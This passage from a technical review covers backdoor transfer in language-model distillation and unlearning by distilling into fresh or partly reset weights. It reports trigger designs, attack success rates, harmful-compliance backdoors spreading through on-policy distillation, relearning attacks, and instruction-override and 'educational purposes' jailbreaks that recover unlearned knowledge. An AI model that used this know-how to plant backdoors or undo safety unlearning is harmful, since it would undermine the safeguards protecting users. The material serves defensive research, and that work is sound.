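The results changed when the researchers built triggers from words common in the distillation data. A backdoor that made the model answer in French then worked 62.8% of the time in a Llama 2 student, and the students rarely answered in French without the trigger. It worked 68.6% of the time in a Mistral student, so using another developer's model as the student gave no protection. Number sequences, by contrast, pass preferences between different models only weakly.

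To test the role of word frequency, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca example that contained any of the trigger's words, then gradually put these examples back. The student's backdoor became stronger as they restored more examples. On prompts containing any of these words, the teacher's probabilities apparently shift a little towards the backdoor behaviour even when its text looks normal. This fits Mansurov's table, where the common-word trigger worked best with ordinary instructions and worst with number sequences, which contain no words.

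Rare triggers reached about 22% in one study and less than 6% in the other. The behaviours the triggers were meant to cause may explain some of the difference. Chat models already refuse some requests, so a small influence may be enough to make them refuse more, while answering harmful requests goes against their safety training.

A harmful backdoor can also make a student less safe whether or not the trigger is present. When De Muri and colleagues distilled the version of Llama 2 that answers harmful requests into Mistral, the student gave harmful answers to 20.7% of requests with the trigger and 21.1% without it. Measuring only the attack success rate, which is the rate with the trigger, would make this general loss of safety look like a transferred backdoor.

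### Broad changes and conditional ones

Mansurov and colleagues also tested whether distillation passes on what a teacher has learned about a benchmark. They trained teachers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, or on ARC-Challenge, which uses school science questions. They then distilled the teachers in the same four ways, with no benchmark questions in the data. The students' average accuracy rose in every case:

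| Benchmark | Before distillation | Text, numbers | Text, instructions | Logits, numbers | Logits, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 26.3% | 29.4% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 31.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 72.7% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.2% |

The GPQA results are weak evidence. The students started close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The test has 198 questions, so three points correspond to about six of them. The smallest Qwen student answered only three more questions correctly after training on the benchmark teacher's numbers than after training on a clean teacher's.

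ARC gives better evidence, at least for Qwen. The same student's score rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after training on number sequences from the benchmark teacher, but fell to 47.4% after training on sequences from a clean one. The Gemma students' scores barely changed. Their teacher scored 88.6% after its ARC training, slightly less than the original model's 89.4%, so it may have learned nothing useful to pass on.

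Some of what the teachers passed on may have been skill with the test's format rather than knowledge of science. The teachers were trained to answer with a single letter, the same format the tests used. In the random-network experiment of Dubiński and colleagues, the student trained on text likewise learned the answer format but not the task.

Mansurov and colleagues think the effects of benchmark training pass from teacher to student through text more easily than a backdoor does, because benchmark training changes the teacher's behaviour in many places, while a backdoor changes it mainly when the trigger is present. If benchmark training raises the probability of a common word from 20% to 22% wherever it might appear, the word will occur about 2,200 times in 10,000 such places instead of 2,000. That difference is about five times the typical chance variation, so a student can learn it from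 text.

If a backdoor makes the teacher refuse one ordinary prompt in ten thousand, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 sampled answers will contain no refusals, though the teacher's logits would still contain evidence of the backdoor.

### With enough text, a backdoor can pass

If text carries a weak signal of a backdoor rather than none, a much larger dataset should eventually pass the backdoor on. Dubiński and colleagues found that it can. Their teacher, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, answered in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Three students, all copies of the original Qwen model, learned from number sequences that the teacher wrote.

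After learning from the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 sequences, the three students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names, and never on prompts with male names or no name. The rate for female names varied widely between students, at 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%. The average was still 20.2% for female names that were not in the teacher's training data, so the students had learned the general condition rather than a list of names.

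Dubiński and colleagues then trained another student on text alone, using 4.5 million sequences from a different teacher with the same backdoor. This student first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. Its rate reached 17.0% late in training and ended at 8.5%.

This doesn't conflict with Mansurov's results. Mansurov's students made three passes through 3,000 examples, or 9,000 in all. Dubiński's student needed nearly 400 times as many before it showed any sign of the backdoor, so nobody would expect a sign after 9,000. Training on text evidently slows this kind of transfer greatly but doesn't prevent it.

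Other differences between the experiments also favoured transfer in Dubiński's. When training on probabilities, the researchers kept only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher, which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do. They also limited the LoRA additions to the attention layers. With additions of the same size throughout the network, the students answered in French at most 1% of the time. Mansurov and colleagues trained all the weights. The trigger may matter too, since a language model has already learned something about female names but nothing about "BadMagic".

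The practical risk is therefore hard to judge. Commercial distillation can easily involve millions of examples, but the conditions are rarely so favourable to the backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues think larger and more varied datasets might also strengthen transfer, because some of the text may be related to the backdoor behaviour.

### Prompts that contain the trigger

In the experiments described so far, the full trigger was absent or very rare in the distillation data. *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can also place some triggered prompts in that data. The backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests. The teacher and student were both Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and 2% of about 10,000 prompts contained the trigger.

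They compared the usual methods with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. This lets the student learn from its own mistakes, and developers increasingly use it to improve finished models. The table shows how often the students gave harmful answers:

| Who writes the text | What the student imitates | With trigger | Without trigger |
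|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Sampled text | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Teacher | Probabilities, forward divergence | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Teacher | Probabilities, reverse divergence | 53.3% | 16.7% |
| Student | Probabilities, reverse divergence | 89.2% | 15.8% |

When the prompts contain the trigger, training on text no longer protects the student, because the teacher's answers to those prompts contain the backdoored behavior. The three methods that use the teacher's text differ by less than the variation in the results. The developer could, however, notice the harmful answers and delete them. With about 200 triggered prompts and a teacher whose backdoor works at least 85% of the time, there would be roughly 170 such answers.

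On-policy distillation passed on more of the backdoor, and filtering helped less. The student can learn the backdoor from its own refusals. When Fu and colleagues deleted every harmful answer the student wrote, it still acquired the backdoor, which again became stronger as the share of triggered prompts rose.

To see how, suppose the student begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. Without the trigger, the teacher gives the same probabilities, so the student has nothing to change. With the trigger, the teacher gives "Sorry" 10% and "Sure" 90%. With $q$ for the student's probabilities and $p$ for the teacher's, the reverse divergence is

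$$D=\sum_i q(i)\log\frac{q(i)}{p(i)}=0.9\ln 9+0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{9}\approx 1.76.$$

The gradient for each logit is $q(i)\big(\log\frac{q(i)}{p(i)}-D\big)$, which is 0.9 × (2.20 − 1.76) ≈ 0.40 for "Sorry" and 0.1 × (−2.20 − 1.76) ≈ −0.40 for "Sure". The next training step therefore makes "Sorry" less likely and "Sure" more likely on triggered prompts, even if the student wrote "Sorry".

Fu and colleagues confirmed that this difference in the teacher's probabilities matters by removing it. They averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for each triggered prompt and its clean counterpart, then trained the students on that average for both prompts. The students behaved almost the same with and without the trigger.

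In on-policy distillation, a backdoor can pass from teacher to student even when very few prompts contain the trigger. With triggers in 0.5% of the prompts, or about 50, the backdoor worked between 31.7% and 71.7% of the time across four teacher-student pairs. The largest pair used a teacher with 32 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion.

### Distilling from a small clean teacher

A defender who wants to keep a large backdoored model can use it as the student and a small clean model as the teacher. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this method W2SDefense in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*. They fine-tuned BERT, a small and much older language model, on clean labelled examples of the task. They then trained the large model with LoRA on the same examples to give the right labels and to match BERT's output probabilities and final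 internal features.

When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, a backdoor triggered by rare characters worked 92.9% to 99.8% of the time after ordinary LoRA training on clean data, and 2.2% to 7.0% of the time after W2SDefense. Accuracy stayed near 96%. W2SDefense was less effective when the trigger was a type of sentence structure and the task was to sort news stories by topic, with the backdoor still working 16.4% to 46.8% of the time.

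The output probabilities contributed little. Zhao and colleagues used a backdoor triggered by a whole sentence to compare the parts of the method. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

| What the student learns from | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 99.9 | 90.2 | 83.1 |
| Labels and output probabilities | 84.3 | 91.2 | 68.5 |
| Labels and internal features | 5.4 | 5.8 | 32.6 |
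| All three | 9.1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

On clean reviews, the backdoored model already gives nearly the right answers, so training it to match a clean teacher's probabilities corrects very little. But BERT's internal features are quite different from the large model's, so matching them probably forces the large model to reorganise how it represents a review, which also disrupts the backdoor.

W2SDefense did worse in a later comparison in *BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which used BERT as the backdoored model too. The backdoor still worked 27.3% of the time on film reviews, 17.6% on offensive posts and 3.3% on news, averaged over six attacks. On film reviews, distilling the backdoored model into a copy of itself on clean data left attack success at 92.9%, compared with 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

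Their own method reduced this to 1.8%, with an average accuracy of 90.6%. The method requires access to the poisoned training data. The defender first trains a copy of the model on a few hundred clean examples with deliberately wrong labels. This ruins the copy's ordinary skill but leaves most of the backdoor, so inputs on which it still agrees with the original are probably poisoned. The defender then alternates between training the student to imitate the backdoored model on clean inputs and training it to disagree with that model on the suspected ones.

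A defender who has found the trigger can use the backdoored model as a clean teacher. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes this method for models that write by filling in masked words. The student starts as a copy of the teacher. The teacher receives a prompt without the trigger, and the student learns to give the teacher's answer to the same prompt with the trigger added. A second term in the loss keeps the student's answers to clean prompts unchanged.

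These defences all keep the backdoored model's weights, so a little fine-tuning might bring the backdoor back even when the attack success rate is low. Most of the results come from tasks with a few fixed answers, but Zhao and colleagues tested one backdoor in a summarization model, where the attack success rate fell from 95.6% to 0.2%.

### Choosing the signal and the data

A developer who doesn't trust the teacher should first consider where the prompts come from, because imitating either the teacher's text or its probabilities is unsafe if an attacker can put triggers in the prompts. The best prompts come from a source the attacker couldn't have altered. Using a public dataset unchanged is riskier, since an attacker can look up which words are common in it.

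With clean prompts, training on sampled text is much safer than training on logits. Using only a few of the logits is a poor substitute for using text. Dubiński's student models learned the French backdoor from the probabilities of just 29 tokens, all of them used for writing number sequences. With text, the developer can also read the answers and delete any that show unwanted behaviour. On-policy distillation is a bad choice with a suspect teacher, because the student's text can look harmless while the student learns the backdoor from the teacher's probabilities.

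It is unclear how much quality the student loses by learning only from text. In Mansurov's experiments, text and logits passed on benchmark skill about equally well, and Kim and Rush's translation students also did well with text alone. However, text gives the student less information per example, so the developer may need more examples to reach the same quality. Using more examples would also give a backdoor more opportunity to pass to the student.

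If the developer needs the probabilities, they can filter them with a method from Fu and colleagues. Before training, a language model replaces rare words in each prompt with synonyms. The teacher then computes its probabilities for both versions of the prompt. Wherever the probabilities differ by more than a chosen threshold, the student learns from the version with the synonyms.

This reduced attack success from 89.2% to 15.0% in the on-policy experiment, but a strict threshold also costs the student some of its ability. The table shows attack success alongside scores for following instructions (IFEval) and general knowledge (MMLU):

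| Threshold | Attack success | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| 0.0025 | 15.0% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| 0.01 | 31.7% | 75.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 78.1% | 64.3% |

Fu and colleagues recommend 0.0025, a value they chose by measuring attack success. A defender can't measure that without knowing the trigger. The filter also doesn't affect common words, so it would probably miss triggers like those De Muri and colleagues tested.

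## Removing hazardous knowledge by unlearning first and distilling into fresh weights

Hazardous knowledge is harder to keep out of the transfer data than a rare trigger, because copying a model's general abilities requires broad text, which includes biology and computer security. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al.) therefore uses unlearning to stop the teacher from showing the unwanted capability, then distills the teacher into a student with random weights. Restoring the capability took much more training in the student than in the unlearned teacher.

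### Why the teacher has to change

If one token in ten thousand in a general text collection comes from a passage about dangerous biology, a trillion tokens contain a hundred million from such passages. An ordinary teacher would give the student its best predictions for every one.

The developer could try to delete such passages, but this requires classifying the whole collection, and logit distillation can still leak what the filter removed. Suppose the secret is the town where a company stores a dangerous chemical, and the filter has deleted every sentence that mentions that town. The data still contains "The company's head office is in", followed by the name of another town. The teacher associates the company with both towns, so it may well give the storage town a noticeable probability as the next word, and the student learns to do the same.

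Hinton's student learned to recognise a 3 in much this way. Behrens and Zdeborová also found this kind of leak with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned it to link random token sequences to classes, and students trained on its probabilities for some of the sequences could classify the others better than chance.

If unlearning works, the teacher no longer assigns extra probability to the storage town in any sentence, and the developer can leave the text unchanged. In the language experiment of Lee and colleagues, half of the transfer data was in Korean, the capability they wanted to remove. The student was trained on all of it, but only to match the predictions of a teacher that had become useless at Korean.

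Unlearning before distilling also requires much less labelling than filtering the pretraining data. The paper reports that the unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of that data, whereas filtering requires labelling all of it.

The drawback is that the teacher has to generalise from a small forget set to everything related in the transfer data. This proved difficult for the biology part of the weapons-knowledge benchmark. Its forget and retain texts differ in many ways unrelated to danger, and Lee and colleagues suspect that their models learned to tell them apart by those differences. They used another language model to turn both kinds of text into questions and answers, which left fewer irrelevant differences to learn.

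### Three unlearning methods and their losses

Lee and colleagues prepared teachers with three existing methods. Each method continues training the model with a loss that has one term for the forget set $F$ and another for the retain set $R$.

Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget set. If $q(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token $y$ after the text $x$, the loss is

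$$L_{\text{GD}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[-\log q(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[-\log q(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the usual training loss. The first has a minus sign, so each step makes the correct token less likely on forget text. This first term has no minimum, because $-\log q$ grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, so somebody has to decide when to stop.

Maximum entropy gives the model a definite target on forget text, which is the uniform distribution $u$ over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

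$$L_{\text{ME}}=\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,u)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[-\log q(y\mid x)\big].$$

Written in this direction, the divergence equals $\log V$ minus the entropy of the model's predictions, hence the method's name. It is zero when the model assigns every token the same probability.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal activity and leaves the outputs to follow. Let $h(x)$ be the activity at certain layers, $h_0(x)$ the same activity in the original model, and $r$ a random direction. The loss is

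$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{F}\,\lVert h(x)-c\,r\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert h(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $c$ sets how far to push the activity and $\alpha$ how strongly to preserve the rest. On forget text, the later layers then receive something meaningless.

The table shows how these methods affected the language model's average loss per token. A higher loss means worse predictions. The table includes gradient difference and maximum entropy at the highest learning rate tested, and RMU at its lowest and highest rates.

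| Model | English (retain) | Korean (forget) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4.94 | 3.47 |
| Gradient difference | 5.08 | 35.13 |
| Maximum entropy | 4.99 | 12.38 |
| RMU, lowest learning rate | 5.46 | 7.27 |
| RMU, highest learning rate | 9.85 | 11.28 |

The model uses the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000 tokens. Guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of ln 256,000 ≈ 12.45. Maximum entropy brought the Korean loss almost exactly to this level and hardly affected English.

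Gradient difference pushed the model far below random guessing, to a geometric mean probability of about $e^{-35}$ for the correct Korean token. The model could be specifically suppressing the correct token, in which case its probabilities still contain the knowledge, or it could be putting nearly all its probability on something irrelevant. The second seems more likely, since students distilled from this model later resisted relearning.

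Unlearning with gradient difference and maximum entropy took only 100 training steps on the language model and 10 on the arithmetic model, which had taken 1,000 steps to train. Ten steps are unlikely to have removed everything the arithmetic model had learned about multiplication.

### Two students with the same outputs

Before testing these teachers, Lee and colleagues asked whether training on outputs, if it worked perfectly, could remove a capability. Ordinary unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen the forget data. They had small models that had never seen that data, so they could use one as the teacher.

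In the language setting, each model had 100 million parameters. The capable model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, while the data-filtered model trained only on the English. In the arithmetic setting, each model had 300 million parameters. The capable model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division from equations and short word problems, mixed with ordinary English. The data-filtered model's training data had more English in place of the multiplication and division.

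Lee and colleagues then trained two students, one starting from the capable model and one from random weights, to match the filtered model's probabilities. The transfer data covered both domains, so the students also had to match the filtered model's poor predictions on Korean or multiplication. By the end of training, both students' divergence from the filtered model was close to zero.

The students differed under a relearning attack of up to 500 steps on forget data. The student that started as the capable model soon recovered Korean, or multiplication and division. The student that started from random weights relearned at nearly the same pace as the filtered model. This was true at every learning rate, including the one that worked best for the attacker. Since the students had the same teacher and loss, their starting weights are the obvious explanation.

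A network with two weights shows how models with identical outputs can differ like this. Suppose its output on a forget question is $f=ab$, where $a$ stands for the knowledge and $b$ for a gate that lets it through, and the correct output is 5. A suppressed model with $a=5$ and $b=0$ outputs 0, and so does an ignorant one with $a=0.1$ and $b=0$.

An attacker trains both models on the squared error $\tfrac12(f-5)^2$ with a learning rate of 0.04. The gradient for the gate $b$ is $(f-5)a$. For the suppressed model, this gradient is −25, so one step raises $b$ from 0 to 1 and the output to 5. For the ignorant model, it is −0.5, so the same step raises $b$ to only 0.02 and the output to 0.002. The ignorant model needs about 20 steps to get halfway to the correct output.

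How fast a model relearns depends on the gradient, which depends on weights that the outputs need not reveal. A tester could ask the two students any number of questions, or compare their full probabilities on ordinary text, and see no sign that one was much easier to retrain. Gradient difference, maximum entropy and refusal training all aim to change a model's outputs, but in this experiment, outputs that were almost exactly right did not prevent fast relearning.

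The result may hold beyond these toy capabilities. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) examined models that had unlearned particular texts. After one pass of fine-tuning on those texts, the models could reproduce much more of them than a model learning them for the first time. A measure of the knowledge in the models' internal activity stayed fairly stable during this fine-tuning, as one would expect if the knowledge had been there all along.

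### Distilling an unlearned teacher

Nobody who already has a good data-filtered model needs to distill it to remove the capability. The practical question is whether an unlearned teacher, which still has the knowledge in its weights, can take the filtered model's place. The method that Lee and colleagues call Unlearn-and-Distill works as follows:

1. Apply one of the three unlearning methods to the capable model, and check that it has lost the unwanted skill without losing too much of the rest.
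2. Create a student with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Train the student to match the unlearned teacher's probabilities, using the forward divergence and the original pretraining data without labels.

They tried all three methods in both settings and attacked each student with the same relearning procedure. Every student regained the capability more slowly than its teacher, and some were nearly as slow as the data-filtered model. The advantage also held when they averaged over the attacker's learning rates instead of choosing the most successful one.

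This is good evidence that most of the teacher's suppressed knowledge does not transfer to the student. It also fits the subliminal learning experiments, where traits usually transfer much more easily if the teacher and student share starting weights. Here the student had to learn from scratch using the teacher's outputs, which were nearly useless on forget text.

The student differs slightly from a model that was never trained on the subject. A student of the maximum-entropy teacher was trained on a lot of Korean to give nearly uniform predictions, so it may do worse on Korean than a model that was never trained on it. This is a kind of suppression, but the student seems to have little hidden knowledge of Korean for an attacker to recover. A developer would probably want to replace the near-uniform predictions afterwards with something more useful, such as a clear refusal.

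The student also inherits any damage the unlearning did to the teacher's other skills. It takes about as long to train as the original model, since Lee and colleagues gave it the same number of training steps. Compared with data filtering, the method therefore saves labelling rather than computing, although starting the student as a copy of the teacher with noise mixed into all its weights can reduce computing too.

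The method's performance on a large model is harder to predict. The experiments with completely fresh weights used very small models, and the language model was poor even at English. Its loss of 4.94 is equivalent to choosing among about 140 equally likely tokens at each step. English and Korean are also easy to tell apart. Multiplication and addition are more alike, but dangerous virology may be even closer to the virology that doctors and vaccine developers need. In that case, the teacher would have to unlearn one and keep the other even when both appear in the same paragraph.

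### A teacher that still knew some multiplication

RMU gave the weakest result on arithmetic. Its student resisted relearning better than the unlearned teacher but less well than the other distilled students. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a poor teacher, and their tests of different learning rates show the problem:

| Teacher | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
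| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| Gradient difference, learning rate 0.000007 | 90.8% | 83.3% |
| Gradient difference, learning rate 0.000008 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| Maximum entropy, chosen setting | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| RMU, lowest learning rate | 75.8% | 22.8% |
| RMU, chosen setting | 61.5% | 6.8% |
| RMU, somewhat higher learning rate | 44.3% | 2.5% |

No RMU setting produced a good teacher. The teacher chosen had lost over a quarter of its accuracy at addition and subtraction and still solved about one in fifteen multiplication or division problems. A higher learning rate removed more of the unwanted skill, but the model then got most additions wrong. Gradient difference could produce a much better teacher, but whether it unlearned almost everything or almost nothing depended on tiny changes in the learning rate.

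An accuracy of 6.8% may also understate how much the teacher could pass on. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer to 7 × 8 a probability of 30% and some wrong answer 40%. A test that counts only the most likely answer would mark this wrong, but the student still learns that 56 is a strong candidate. Across thousands of problems, the student could learn a good deal of multiplication this way. Maximum entropy directly counters this by training the model to treat all answers alike. RMU only disturbs the model's internal activity, and its loss doesn't require the outputs to be uninformative.

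This explanation is plausible but untested. In the language setting too, even the gentlest version of RMU hurt English more than the other methods did, yet Lee and colleagues report disappointing results only for arithmetic. Perhaps robustness depends less on damage to the retained skills than on how much of the unwanted skill remains. That would fit the language result, since even the gentlest version more than doubled the loss on Korean, the unwanted skill.

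Before distilling, a developer should compare the teacher's probabilities for the correct answers with chance, or with those of a model known to lack the knowledge. A teacher that has only learned to refuse would be a particularly bad choice if the transfer data consists of ordinary documents. It may refuse a user's questions but still predict the next word of a virology textbook accurately, and the student would learn from those predictions.

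### Distilling back into the same weights

Several other unlearning methods use distillation but start the student as a copy of the model that has the knowledge. This takes far less compute than training a new student. However, the matching experiment indicates that it can leave the knowledge in place even if the student imitates its teacher perfectly, so it matters what the designers of these methods mean by "robust".

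*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a method to stop language models from reciting private or copyrighted text. At each position in a memorised passage, the method subtracts a fixed amount $\gamma$ from the model's own logit for the token that comes next in the passage. The student then learns to match the softmax of the adjusted logits.

Suppose the memorised text continues with "Smith", and the logits are 10 for "Smith", 7 for "Jones" and 6 for "Brown". The model gives "Smith" a probability of about 94%. Setting $\gamma=5$ lowers the logit for "Smith" to 5 and leaves the other two unchanged. The probabilities become about 9%, 67% and 24%, so the student learns to write "Jones" instead.

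This target never changes, so training stabilises once the student reaches it. Gradient ascent (gradient difference without the retain term) has no such end point and can continue until the model produces gibberish. Dong and colleagues compared UNDIAL with negative preference optimisation, a gentler version of gradient ascent, on a model with 125 million parameters. They measured how much memorised text each model still reproduced, and its MAUVE score, which rates from 0 to 1 how closely generated text resembles human writing.

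| Model | Memorised text reproduced | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| Negative preference optimisation, stronger setting | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma=3$ | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma=10$ | 0.019 | 0.450 |

UNDIAL removed more of the memorised text, and the model still wrote readable prose, though noticeably worse than before. Dong and colleagues call the method robust in the sense that it doesn't collapse under different learning rates, larger forget sets or repeated requests to remove more text. This is useful, but it has little to do with whether an attacker can bring the text back. Lee and colleagues later included UNDIAL in their relearning tests. The version of their method that starts the student as a noisy copy of the unlearned teacher held up better than the other unlearning methods at every strength of attack.

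In *DUET* (2026), Zhong, Yang and Zhu used a prompted model as the teacher. They told it that it had unlearned the Harry Potter books and should answer as if it had never known them. This works well until a user tells the model to ignore its instructions, so they trained a copy of the model to behave the same way without the prompt.

The student matches the teacher's raw logits at the first position of the answer, for the $K=1{,}000$ tokens that the teacher ranks highest:

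$$L_{\text{DUET}}=\sum_{i\in \text{top }K}\ell\big(g_S^{\,i}(x),\;g_T^{\,i}(\text{prompt}+x)\big).$$

Here $g_S^{\,i}$ and $g_T^{\,i}$ are the student's and teacher's logits for token $i$, and $\ell$ is a squared error for small differences that grows linearly for large ones. The same loss applies to questions about Harry Potter and to unrelated questions, since the prompt hardly affects the unrelated ones. The training set contained 100 questions of each kind, about 2,200 tokens in total.

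For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 40.0 to 6.0 on a 100-point scale, while its MMLU score stayed at about 61%. Zhong and colleagues also tested UNDIAL on these questions. It reduced the overlap only to 29.1, though its designers had optimised it for a different goal.

A prompt telling the model to disregard earlier instructions raised the overlap from 4.5 to 37.6 for the prompted teacher, but only from 6.0 to 7.3 for the DUET student. DUET also held up fairly well when the model had to continue a passage instead of answering a question. It did worse when questions were presented as being for educational purposes or for fan fiction. Such prompts drew the forbidden information out of the student 35.6% of the time, slightly less often than with three other unlearning methods.

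None of these tests involves further training. They show that the unlearning is harder for a user to cancel than a prompt, which matters for a model behind a company's interface. For a model with public weights, a more relevant test would be to fine-tune it on a few Harry Potter questions. DUET would probably fail this test, because it changes little more than how the model begins its answers, and the jailbreaks show that much of the knowledge is still there. Zhong and colleagues note that a model may refuse on the surface and still have deep knowledge of the subject.

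Their experiments support what the RMU case suggests about choosing a teacher. When they used a gradient-ascent teacher that had lost most of its general knowledge, the student's overlap was 19.5, compared with about 5 with the prompted teacher. The student's MMLU score also fell to 54.5%. When they prompted the teacher to refuse every question, the student forgot less about Harry Potter and became much worse at answering unrelated questions.

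Other recent methods also distill into the existing weights. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) combines the model's logits with those of two auxiliary models to avoid the unwanted text, then trains the original model to imitate the combination. *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) applies a method like DUET's to models that handle both images and text, and again tests it against prompts that try to reverse the unlearning.

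### Relearning without fresh weights

Some papers do report that methods that keep the old weights can resist relearning. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami et al., 2026) builds on UNDIAL's idea but changes the targets at only some positions in each passage. Names, dates and other specific facts tend to be harder to predict than the words around them, even in memorised text. SHRED therefore selects the positions where the correct token has the lowest probability and removes that token from the target. At all other positions, the student must match the original model, which helps preserve its general language ability.

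In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model had memorised a set of facts and reproduced them perfectly. After SHRED, its output's overlap with the original text was 0.113, close to the 0.119 of a model trained without those facts, and its MMLU score rose slightly. SHRED did more harm on news articles, where the score for knowledge the model should have kept fell from 0.552 to 0.389. Hu and colleagues report that SHRED also resists relearning attacks. If that holds up against strong attackers, the conclusion of the matching experiment would apply to fewer cases, perhaps because a handful of memorised facts is easier to erase than a whole language.

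In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) made a model forget the faces of fictitious people while keeping what it knew about them from text. The model's accuracy on questions about the faces fell from 45.8% to about 29%. An attack that fine-tuned the model for five passes on a fifth of the forgotten pictures raised accuracy only from 29.3% to 30.6%, compared with a rise from 29.1% to 37.4% for a competing method.

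However, distillation may not be the reason the unwanted faces are hard to recover. In this method, the original model serves as the teacher only for pictures the student should still recognise, and separate steps make the student forget the unwanted faces. One of these steps deletes the neurons that respond most strongly to those faces. This destroys part of the old weights, much as starting from fresh weights does, and could be why the faces are hard to recover.

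A model can still relearn hazardous knowledge from a few examples after ordinary unlearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) applied negative preference optimisation to Zephyr-7B and reduced its accuracy on the biology questions of the weapons-knowledge benchmark to 26%, about the level of guessing. Relearning on 60 examples brought it back to 63%, close to the 63.7% that Zhong and colleagues measured for the original model.

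Accuracy after the same attack was only 36% when the loss included an extra term meant to make the weights harder to fine-tune. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports less recovery when unlearning changes minor components of the model's internal activity that other methods leave alone. So fresh weights aren't the only way to slow an attacker down. But an attack with sixty examples is very small. The attacker in Lee and colleagues' language experiments trained on about 8 million tokens and could choose the best of ten learning rates, and the distilled students still came close to the data-filtered model in some cases.

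## Resetting only part of the weights to save compute

Unlearn-and-Distill takes about as much training as the original model did, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which uses less compute by starting the student as a damaged copy of the unlearned model. More damage makes the unwanted capability harder to bring back, but repairing the model then takes more compute.

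### Damage and repair

UNDO has three steps:

1. Apply an existing unlearning method to the original model. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher, shrink all the copy's weights towards zero and add some random noise. This damaged copy is the student.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's probabilities until it has recovered the skills worth keeping.

The second step changes each weight as follows:

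$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the kind that engineers use to start a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weight to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. For an old weight of 0.50 and noise of 0.20, with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, the new weight is

$$0.4\times 0.50+0.6\times 0.1\times 0.20=0.200+0.012=0.212.$$

When $\alpha=0$, the student is an exact copy of the teacher. When $\alpha=\beta=1$, its weights are only noise, and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill. UNDO damages all the weights to the same degree, whereas the partial reset that Pang and colleagues used on image classifiers replaced some weights completely and left the others unchanged.

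Shrinking the weights causes nearly all the damage in this example. Shrinking alone destroys no information, because dividing every weight by 0.4 would recover the teacher exactly. It helps because the repair then restores only the behavior the teacher still shows.

The two-weight network from the previous section illustrates this. Its output on a forget question is $ab$, where $a$ stands for the knowledge and $b$ for the gate, and the unlearned teacher has $a=5$ and $b=0$. Shrinking with $\alpha=0.6$ lowers $a$ to 2. The student's output is still 0, the same as the teacher's, so the repair leaves $a$ at 2 while it rebuilds the wanted skills elsewhere. One step of the earlier attack then raises the student's output to 0.8, compared with 5 for the teacher and 0.002 for a model that never had the knowledge. With $\alpha=0.8$, the same step raises it to only 0.2.

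### How much robustness the compute buys

Lee and colleagues tried eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, on the same small language and arithmetic models as before. The teachers had unlearned Korean, or multiplication and division, with the maximum-entropy method. Each repair ended when the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained skills or had gone through the pretraining data once.

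They then ran relearning attacks and measured robustness on a scale set by two other models:

$$R=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

$P$ is a model's performance on the forget task after the attack. Suppose the attack brings multiplication accuracy to 80% in the model that was only unlearned, 50% in the data-filtered model and 65% in the UNDO student. Then $R=(65-80)/(50-80)=0.5$, so UNDO closes half the gap between the other two models. A value of 1 means the student resists the attack as well as the data-filtered model, which can still relearn a good deal.

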